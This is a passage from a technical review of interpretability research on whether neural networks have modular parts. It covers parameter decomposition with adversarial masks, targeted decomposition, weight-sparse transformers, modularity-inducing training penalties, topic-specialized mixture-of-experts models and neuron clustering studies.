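| Only A | −5 |
| Only B | +5 |

Two parts that cancel each other are both unimportant under the easier rule, but VPD counts both as important because the output depends on whether each one is there. Without this stricter rule, a decomposition could include an extra cancelling pair and still add up to the right weights and look just as sparse.

The VPD team gives a more extreme case. For every text in the training data, we could invent a part that produces the right output on its own, and call it important for that text only. One last part, never called important, would make the parts add up to the original weights. This decomposition would need only one part per text and reproduce every output, even though we never looked inside the network. It would fail the stricter test, because switching on some of the other invented parts would ruin the output.

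The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the network's behaviour on one text and another does so for a second, a network with both sets switched on should reproduce the behaviour on both texts. In principle, researchers could combine many local explanations into an account of the whole network.

The easier rule, which uses the importances themselves as masks, can mislead, as an example from the language model shows. After the text "<u, v", the original model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant subcomponents from the output of the second attention layer lowers this to 0.015, so the model relies on them. In a reduced network that used the importances as masks, removing the same subcomponents left the probability at about 1. In a reduced network that the team had tested with adversarial masks, it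 fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

### Random and worst-case masks

VPD can't check every combination of masks, so it samples them in two ways. Stochastic ablation draws each r at random and applies the masks to a random subset of the weight matrices. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to find values of r that change the output as much as possible. It takes three ascent steps for each update of the subcomponents, starting from the values of r reached in the previous update.

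Random masks test the average case and rarely include the worst one. When the team trained a decomposition without the adversarial part, a search could find masks that made the model's predictions worse than random.

However, an unlimited search would be too strict for a network in superposition. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add noise to an output, 50 of them adding 0.01 and the other 50 adding -0.01. The noise cancels, and we would want to call all 100 unimportant. But a search could remove the 50 negative ones and leave an error of 0.5. The team therefore evaluates decompositions with masks that share the same r across a batch of texts, so that the search has to find flaws that affect many texts at once.

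### The five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimize a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the model's output under the worst masks found |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance minimality | High importances, so that few subcomponents matter at each position |
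| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter at many positions |
| Remainder | The squared size of Δ |

The first two measure the change with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

The importance loss sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, where g is a subcomponent's importance. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss at the start and 0.40 at the end. Late in training, a small importance therefore lowers the total loss only if it noticeably improves the output.

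The frequency loss penalises merging unrelated circuits into one subcomponent, as in the earlier example of 64 circuits. Each subcomponent contributes s log₂(1 + s), where s is the sum of gᵖ over all positions. A subcomponent that serves two circuits, each needed at four different positions, is fully important at eight positions and contributes 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two separate subcomponents would contribute 4 log₂ 5 each, or about 18.6 together. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so only the frequency loss is lower for two subcomponents.

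The team had a practical reason to add this loss. In some decompositions, they saw signs that a subcomponent took part in one computation when the value it read was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative. They are not confident that their penalty is the best remedy, and they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### Results on a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. The team split all 24 of its weight matrices, other than those that turn words into vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, only about 10,000 of these had an average importance above one in a million and so counted as alive. On average, 205 had a nonzero importance at each position, which is 2.1% of those alive and fewer than nine per matrix.

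The next table gives the model's loss on next-token prediction with different subcomponents on and the remainder off. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
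| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The figure of 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to nearly the original weights, but it is not evidence of sparsity, because every subcomponent is active. The figure of 2.94 is a fairer test of the claim that a few parts are enough. It means the correct next token typically gets about a fifth less probability than in the original model. The model still writes similar text in most cases, but it has lost much of what it learned late in training.

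The team compared VPD with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder approximates a fully connected block by turning the block's input into a few active features and predicting the block's output from them. When the team replaced all four blocks, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations, while VPD trains on the model's final output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

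But that transcoder was trained on error-free inputs from the original model. When such transcoders received inputs containing the errors of earlier ones, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions the team tried. So VPD doesn't always give the most accurate reconstruction, but its accuracy depends much less on the test conditions.

### Parts that span attention heads

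An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a query from the current position with keys from other positions, and copies information from the positions that match best. In the second attention layer, which the team studied most closely, no query or key subcomponent lay entirely within one of the six heads, and most had some weight in all of them, although researchers often treat heads as the natural units of attention.

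A subcomponent can have weights in several heads without those heads working together, so the team tested this by ablation. One head in this layer directs about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others do the same less strongly. Removing a single query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. Treating each head as a module would therefore have divided one mechanism among several modules.

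This query subcomponent is important for 96.7% of tokens, and the key subcomponent it works with is important for 99.8%. So some parts of the model matter at almost every position, even though few matter at any one position.

Other mechanisms are more selective. One subcomponent of the query matrix responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It affects attention mainly through two subcomponents of the key matrix that respond to words such as "it" and "there", so it usually matters only when one of those words comes before the verb. In "he was excited", its activation is large but has little effect on the output.

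A full mechanism can also span several matrices. VPD can group subcomponents that tend to matter at the same positions into larger components. These would be the closest thing to modules in this approach. The team rarely used these groups, because most single subcomponents seemed to have a clear role. The grouping also misses subcomponents that work together from different positions, as queries and keys often do.

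### How far the decomposition holds up

The hardest test runs the adversarial search for longer. The table shows how far the model's output then moves from the original, even though the search can alter only the remainder and the subcomponents that are not fully important.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
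| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 steps the model does far worse than uniform guessing. The network depends on some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts.

The team points out that complete robustness would be undesirable because circuits in superposition produce noise. But in this test, the same values of r had to work for 128 texts at once, so noise that happens to be harmful in one text is unlikely to explain the whole collapse. The team suspects that much more robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is necessary before explanations of single texts can be combined. They suggest that, in practice, a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform.

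Decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms. If two mechanisms can each do a job alone, the losses push the decomposition towards treating one of them as unimportant. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and their decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. Someone trying to delete a piece of knowledge might therefore remove one copy and leave another in place.

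Sparse use of the weights is also only a proxy for simple computation, because even a few subcomponents can interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the same nonlinearity. The graphs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but one cannot calculate the model's output from them.

The approach also assumes that there are mechanisms to find. In a toy network, researchers know the right answer because they built the task around it. In a language model, they can check only whether a decomposition is sparse, simple and faithful to the outputs, and several different decompositions might meet those criteria. The VPD team calls parts with these properties strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but concedes that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The decompositions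 from their runs with different random starts agreed only partly.

### Decomposing only what one needs

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so in July 2026 Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition, a method for finding only the mechanisms the model uses on a chosen set of inputs. Running the ordinary method on those inputs alone would work poorly because their activations would cover only some directions. The subcomponents would be unconstrained in the other directions, so removing them might damage unrelated behaviour.

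Their solution is to train on two streams of data. For the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the output while an adversarial search switches the remainder Δ on and off. For ordinary text, Δ stays fully on and handles everything not used for the chosen inputs. The loss also penalizes importance on ordinary text, which discourages interference from the subcomponents there.

Vigouroux and Sharkey applied this to CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of these alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. This suggests that the subcomponents capture much of the computation the model uses for CSS but little of what it uses for other languages, although a further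 test suggested that some backup mechanisms were missing.

They also decomposed a model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its word embeddings, using only the inputs "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to either input erased that input's completion and left the model's output on other text almost unchanged. Removing subcomponents that the ordinary method learned from the two inputs alone had heavy side effects. This is good evidence that the second stream of data works as intended, but short memorized phrases are an easy test.

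The parts the method finds depend on the chosen inputs. Applying it to the four-layer model with the two phrases gave 77 subcomponents, whereas the full decomposition uses 1,708 for the same inputs. One reason is that parts that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge into one. This may be harmless for someone who wants to edit a behaviour, but it means the 77 are not simply a subset of the 1,708.

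### Larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) apply a related method to single matrices of models with up to 8 billion parameters. They argue that the weights alone can't determine the right decomposition, and that activations can supply the missing constraint. Their method learns a sparse list of activation features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and gives each feature one rank-one piece of the weights, which is on only when the feature is active. Training compares the sum of the active pieces with the matrix's output, so the learning signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model.

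Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces had consistent meanings. They gave a language model four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth on which another piece was active, and asked it to pick out the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | New method | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% |

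On the two larger models, VPD did about as well as guessing. But Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, on one matrix per model, and used the same sparsity-loss coefficient for all three models. The VPD team describes this coefficient as one of the most sensitive settings, which usually needs adjusting for a new model. The result shows that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but is weak evidence that VPD can't transfer to them.

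Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small's layers into 442,368 pieces. They recovered much of a circuit that earlier researchers had found for choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the weights strongly suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit relies on.

This progress involved dropping two of the original requirements. The pieces no longer have to add up to the original weights, and the inactive ones no longer have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because adding them had mixed or negative effects on the method's scores. But the scores measure whether pieces are readable and can be edited selectively, while the requirements are meant to rule out pieces that the network itself doesn't use. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special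 case of their method, so in this form the approach is close to listing the features of a layer.

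## The view that modularity should be trained in

The four views above are about how best to divide a trained network. Supporters of the fifth view would change the training instead. If ordinary training produces tangled networks, an extra penalty or constraint could push them to form separate groups of neurons. Researchers would then not have to search for a rotation, a dictionary or a decomposition of the weights.

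A mild penalty might be enough to make a network modular, since modular and non-modular solutions may work equally well. When Clune and colleagues penalized wiring, small evolved networks became more modular, although this happened even when the task had no separate parts.

### Penalizing links between groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k groups and match each group on one side with a group on the other. Their clusterability score is the share of the squared weights that connect matching groups:

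C = Σ Wᵢⱼ² (i and j in matching groups) / Σ Wᵢⱼ² (all i and j).

Training then minimizes the usual loss minus λC, where λ sets the weight given to modularity. The team mostly used four groups and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, putting the first quarter in the first group and so on. The arbitrary assignment does no harm in a new network, because the neurons in a layer have no meaningful order before training.

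The penalty easily separates the weights into groups. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, the extra training raised the score for four groups from 0.24, about what chance would give, to 0.97 after two passes through the data. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with all its matrices fully divided.

The score C can be high even when many weak links connect the groups. In a matrix that connects 64 neurons to 64 others, four equal groups have 1,024 weights within them and 3,072 between them. If every weight within a group were 1 and every weight between groups were 0.058, C would be 0.99, even though the weights between groups would make up 15% of the total weight.

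Golechha and colleagues tested what each group does by running networks with only that group switched on, and then with only that group switched off. In an image network trained on CIFAR-10, one group was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. But groups in a network trained without the penalty also specialized in particular classes. The team also took Gemma, a language model with about a billion parameters, and trained it further on chemistry questions. Its groups hardly specialized with or without the penalty, and the penalty made it worse at the task. The results for GPT-2 are unclear, because the team interprets the same chart one way in the main text and the opposite way in the appendix.

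The penalty made circuits smaller. For each CIFAR-10 class, the team removed every connection the network did not need to recognize that class. The remaining circuits were on average 61% larger in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The team argues that the modular network's having fewer connections does not fully explain this difference, since only 1,024 of its 271,424 parameters link different groups. That figure seems to count the links within groups, but the correct number, 3,072, is still only about 1% of the parameters.

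The method produced smaller circuits and separate groups of weights, but no more specialization than ordinary training. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the groups of weights may be the wrong size for the functions the networks learn.

### Does a modular layer hold fewer features?

Golechha and colleagues also argue that a modular layer can represent exponentially fewer features, which would make it easier to search. They start from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that n dimensions have room for at least about exp(ε²n/8) nearly perpendicular directions, where ε is the tolerated error. They then estimate the number of features as eⁿ for an undivided layer and as the sum of the corresponding terms for the modules of a divided one. This omits the factor ε²/8 from the exponent, which greatly increases the estimates.

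| Calculation | Undivided layer | Four equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 64 neurons, without the factor | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 64 neurons, with the factor and ε = 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4,096 neurons, with the factor and ε = 0.5 | 4 × 10⁵⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The lemma isn't useful for 64 neurons, because 64 dimensions always have room for 64 directions at exact right angles. For a wide layer the difference is still huge, but only if every feature lies within one group, which the penalty doesn't ensure. The identity matrix is perfectly modular, since each neuron connects only to its counterpart, but it passes on every direction unchanged, including those that mix all the groups. Dense layers before and after it can write and read such directions. The argument would work only if the whole network were divided into the same groups.

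Golechha and colleagues make a similar claim about the regions of input space within which a ReLU network is linear. Each region corresponds to a pattern of neurons that are on or off. The team adds the numbers of patterns in separate groups of neurons, but independent groups can combine their patterns freely, so the numbers should be multiplied. The sum is correct only as a count of the patterns an analyst must examine if she studies each group alone. This reduces her work, but it doesn't mean that the network computes a simpler function.

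### Penalizing long connections

A second method does not fix the number or size of the groups in advance. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced this method, brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space. It penalizes each connection by its length times the absolute value of its weight, so neurons that work together should end up close to each other, as in Clune and colleagues' experiments.

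Gradient descent alone can get stuck with long connections. If a neuron on the left has a strong, useful connection to one on the far right, replacing it with a short connection would mean weakening the useful weight before its replacement worked. The method also swaps the positions of neurons, which keep their connections when they move. A swap leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can shorten many connections at once. *Growing Brains* (2023), which applied the method to recurrent networks, notes that a network that starts out with good performance and long connections would otherwise tend to keep those connections.

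Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a version of this method in reinforcement learning, where a network learns to act from rewards. Their penalty is

L = λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − dₛ)|wᵢⱼ| + 1),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two neurons and dₛ is a constant that adjusts how much distance matters. The logarithm favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. If dᵢⱼ − dₛ is 1, two weights of 1 cost 1.39 together, while a single weight of 2 costs 1.10. A penalty on absolute values would charge the same for both.

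The agents moved around small grids to reach a goal or a key, sometimes while avoiding moving obstacles. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. With a strong enough penalty, each network developed one module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its weights to −50. Disabling any single module mainly suppressed movement along one axis, which is close to a double dissociation. In one network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83%, and in another, up and down moves by 95%.

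The separation was weaker in a less heavily penalized network, where disabling one module cut up and down moves by 91% but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. Removing either the distance weighting or the swapping also made the networks less modular, so sparsity alone does not explain the result.

At the penalty where modules first appeared, the agents' success rate fell by 0.8% in the key task and by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks. The networks also had at least about 90% fewer parameters. However, these tasks are easy to split by axis, because the inputs are the coordinates of objects relative to the agent, the outputs are moves along the same axes, and moving left rarely requires knowing how high the goal is. When Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play the video game Pong, it formed a single module.

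### Making most of the weights zero

The third method limits the number of connections but not where they go. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

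They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For every task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons or channels, and its edges are nonzero weights. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task.

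One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first fully connected block, one neuron activates for both kinds of mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

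Other circuits are harder to isolate. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a model uses six main channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues' main explanation omits further neurons and channels with another 1,217 edges. They think someone could find the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but probably not the bracket circuit.

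### Why few connections discourage superposition

Superposition saves neurons but tends to use more weights. The triangle described earlier fits three features into two neurons. Reading the first feature takes one nonzero weight and reading each of the others takes two, so reading all three takes five. If each feature had its own neuron, three weights would be enough.

The difference in the number of weights grows when features spread over more neurons. Suppose one neuron writes a feature that five later neurons read. If the feature is spread over ten neurons in between, the network needs 10 weights to write it and 50 to read it. If the feature has its own neuron, the network needs six weights in total.

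In an ordinary network, the layers have a fixed width and every weight between them can be used, so saving neurons makes sense. Gao and colleagues fix the number of nonzero weights and can widen the layers without increasing it. Neurons are then plentiful and connections scarce, so it makes more sense to save connections.

Sparse weights also remove a problem that would remain even if we knew all the features of a dense model. Because features pass through a space with too few dimensions, two features that never affect each other on real data can still appear strongly connected. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability research site, calls these connections interference weights. In the triangle, for example, a neuron that reads feature 1 also has an effective weight of −1/2 from feature 2, whether or not that connection is useful. Leo Gao argues in *the difference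 between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights are a straightforward way to rule out such connections.

The incentive doesn't eliminate superposition. In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although less than in dense models. They suggest that much wider layers might remove the remaining superposition, or that a little superposition may always be a net benefit.

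#### Limiting activity instead

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) leave the weights dense and limit how many neurons can be active. Their model, which writes children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each fully connected block, but only the eight most active in each block pass on their values for each token.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how understandable the neurons were by having a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most. The language model then predicted from the description which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron.

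| Network | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Dense, with the same loss | 60.5% |
| Dense, with the same width | 66.7% |
| Eight active neurons per block | 86.6% |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the improvement comes from sparse activity, not from having more neurons. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues also found that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That is a modest increase, but they measured it only on small models and simple stories.

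### Sparse networks need not be modular

A network can be sparse without having any modules. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and each neuron connects to four random neurons in the next layer, only 0.4% of the possible connections are present. But if we divide every layer into ten equal groups in advance, about 90% of the connections lead from one group to another, and a signal from one neuron can reach hundreds of others within five layers. A network with every possible connection inside the ten groups and none between them is perfectly modular, though it has 25 times as many connections.

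The string circuit shows the same difference. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 may be weak or inactive when the model closes a string, but they still connect the circuit to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues find each circuit by starting from a task, so circuits for two tasks can share nodes.

Sparsity therefore mainly helps with the first problem, finding units with a clear meaning. It can make any existing modules easier to see, but it does not cause the units to form modules.

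### Experts that specialize in topics

The subnetworks in a mixture of experts are separate by design, but the neurons inside each one can be as tangled as in any other network. In a standard model, the gate chooses experts separately for each token, and the experts tend to specialize in things like prepositions or punctuation. Text on any topic contains these, so the model needs most of its experts for every topic.

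*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changed this by requiring all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from the same pool. To select the pool, the method averages the gate's probabilities over the document and keeps the experts with the highest averages. The size of the pool varies randomly during training, so that the model learns to work with pools of many sizes. The method doesn't need topic labels because a single document usually stays on one subject.

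Such models also need a penalty that spreads work evenly over the experts. If training applies this penalty to a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many experts, which works against the rule. Wang and colleagues therefore balanced the work over a much larger set of documents.

Their model has 128 experts in each layer and 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active on any token. They compared it with a standard model of the same design trained on the same trillion tokens. For each subject, they then kept only the most relevant experts.

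| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), all experts | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), all experts | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), all experts | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Points lost with 25% of experts | About 10 | About 1 |
| Points lost with 12.5% of experts | About 15 | About 3 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so losing 10 points would remove more than half of the standard model's gain over guessing. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the new model's groups matched topics such as health, US politics, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's groups matched parts of speech.

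This is the strongest evidence that training can produce large functional modules with little loss of performance, although the full model did slightly worse than the standard one on four of five sets of tests. The experiment shows that a few experts are enough for a subject, but not that removing them would destroy the model's ability in that subject alone, because other experts might hold the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for dangerous or unsuitable topics, but this would also require evidence that removing those experts has that effect.

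### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because many neurons die during training and the training calculations remain dense even though the weights are sparse. Better methods could reduce the computation needed, but they doubt that such models will ever match the efficiency of dense ones or reach the abilities of the best models.

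Scaling is a separate problem. Wider models improve the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still considered this unsolved in November 2026. When leogao (2025) announced the OpenAI work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues concede that complex behaviour would produce enormous circuits even under optimistic assumptions, and that some of it may have no simple description.

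Making only part of a model sparse can reduce the loss of ability that sparsity causes. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which looks for explanations of single weights, Jacob Drori combined a sparse core with a dense output layer, and the resulting model lost less ability than a fully sparse one.

In February 2026 Drori reproduced the main OpenAI results, but he also argued in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the small circuits may not match what the full model computes. This could happen because the search selects whatever set of nodes performs the task well while all other nodes are frozen at their averages, and that set might work differently when the rest of the network is running. Removing the nodes damages performance, which shows that the model depends on them, but not that it uses them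 as the circuit diagram suggests. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing nodes this way is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

### From sparse networks back to ordinary ones

Almost everyone uses networks that weren't trained to be modular. The units in a network that was trained to be modular help us understand those networks only if both kinds of network compute in a similar way.

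Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and sparse networks with bridges. They take an existing dense model and train a sparse one alongside it. A bridge before each attention layer and each fully connected block consists of two learned maps, one that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that converts them back. The training loss penalizes inaccurate conversions. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrid models, which switch from dense to sparse layers partway through, or the reverse.

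The team could then edit one understandable channel in the sparse model and translate the edit into the dense model. Editing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, meant to make the model predict a colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model in roughly the expected way, but not that it uses the same circuit, and both results come from models with only four layers. Better evidence of similarity is that dense models failed on long nested lists as the team had predicted from the sparse bracket circuit.

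Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers, whose units they already knew. Each neuron in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. So a dense layer with polysemantic neurons can perform a computation that has a much clearer description in other units. But the researchers chose a computation they knew had such a description, and an ordinary model's computation may not have one.

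Networks with known units are also useful for testing other methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one sparse layer and gave it the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The directions it found still had an average cosine of 0.47 with the true ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which also receives the layer's input, reached 0.71. This is a reason to be cautious about sparse autoencoder results on ordinary models, where there are no known units to check them against.

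Sparse connections may also be possible without training a sparse model from the start. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix of an existing model as a product of two sparse matrices. This gives rank-one pieces, as in the view based on weights, but each piece reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs.

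Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and fully connected matrices in GPT-2 small and then adjusted the nonzero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, versus 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights, and it needed 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. Its circuits were about as small on two of four tasks and worked better on the other two. However, the replacements had about a third as many nonzero weights as the original matrices, which is far more than one in 1,000. In the largest model they tried, which has 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix.

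Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question whether ordinary networks need such training. They found that neurons in the fully connected blocks of ordinary language models describe the computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. If this holds widely, the neurons may already be reasonable units for tracing circuits, though people won't necessarily be able to understand a short list of neurons.

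## Do neuron groups or subspaces carry separate functions?

The five views differ first on whether ordinary training gives a network separate functions, and on where to look for them. Researchers began by looking at groups of neurons. Their results were mixed, and most of the work was done on small networks between 2020 and 2022.

### Clusters in the weights

A network can have a low normalized cut just because a few of its weights are much larger than the rest. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with shuffled copies of itself, in which every layer kept the same weights but in random positions. They made 50 copies of most networks and 100 of the largest ones. If a trained network had a lower cut than all its copies, the arrangement of the weights was probably responsible.

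Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to recognize handwritten digits or clothing. After ordinary training, the team continued training the networks while pruning 90% of the weights. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The table gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group when the network is divided into 12 groups.

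| Network | Trained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Digits, pruned | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Digits, pruned, with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| VGG-16, large photo collection | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, large photo collection | 34.4% | 34.9% |

Every network summarized in the first three rows had a lower cut than all 50 of its copies, so the effect is real. But it is small, since about 70% of the connection weight leaves the group even with pruning and dropout. The small convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, were less clusterable than their copies.

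Filan and colleagues also checked whether the clusters come from learning. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no more clusterable than their copies. Networks that memorized 3,000 of these images were about as clusterable as those that had learned digits. So clusters form when a network learns something, even when the labels are random and there are no meaningful subtasks for the clusters to perform.

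Another test gave networks two digits side by side. When the answer was the sum of the digits, so that each half needed its own processing, the cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network needed only one of them, the gap was only 0.11. This fits the idea that clusters reflect parallel processing. With pictures of clothing, however, the two gaps were similar, at 0.41 and 0.35.

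### Removing the clusters

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters have functions. Local specialization, the concentration of one function in an identifiable group of neurons, is hard to measure automatically, so they used two proxies, importance and coherence. A group is important if removing it lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same things. They compared each group with 19 random, equal-sized sets of neurons from the same layer.

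An unusually large number of groups were more important than random sets of neurons. In VGG-16, removing a typical group did roughly 1.5 times as much damage as removing a random set. In a similar network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, removing a typical group did only about half as much damage as removing a random set, although some groups were very important.

To test coherence, the team searched for a picture that activated a whole group as strongly as possible. In VGG-16, groups found from the weights scored about 9% to 16% higher than random sets. In the CIFAR-10 network, groups found from correlated activations scored about twice as high as random sets, but part of that gain follows from the method, which grouped neurons that responded to the same pictures.

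If the groups had specialized in classes such as dogs or trucks, removing one should have hurt some classes far more than others. Hod and colleagues measured the gap between the most and least affected class for five kinds of network and four ways of forming groups. In all 20 combinations, the typical group had a smaller gap than random neurons did. They also point out that their tests don't identify the subtask a group performs or how groups work together. They recommend the method for finding groups to study further.

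How to group neurons is itself uncertain. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, clustered the neurons of 249 small networks trained on digits in eight ways. Four compared how neurons respond to inputs, and four compared how they affect the output or the loss. The two approaches produced largely different groups within the same layer. Neurons that detect similar things therefore do not necessarily do the same job for the rest of the network.

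Lange and colleagues also found that dropout makes networks look modular by turning neurons into near copies of each other, probably so that one can replace another that is switched off. This raises Q without giving groups of neurons separate functions, and it may explain why dropout had such a clear effect in Filan and colleagues' experiments.

### How few links two groups can share

Béna and Goodman used groups of 100 neurons in an earlier version of their two-group experiment, reported in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021). Each group received one digit, and the network had to output one digit or the other depending on whether both were odd or both even.

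They measured specialization in three ways: how well a small readout from a group could identify each digit, where in the network the weights needed for each digit lay, and how little a group's activity changed when only the other group's digit changed. By the first and third measures, specialization began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5, with fewer than 1% of the possible links between the groups present. The second measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18% of the links present, the groups could have almost no specialization by any measure.

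The networks that Filan and colleagues studied are far less divided than this. If their 12 groups had equal volumes, the pruned digit networks without dropout would have a Q of about 0.18, out of a maximum of 0.92. The comparison is rough because the tasks and numbers of groups differ, but it gives little reason to expect clusters this weak to have separate functions.

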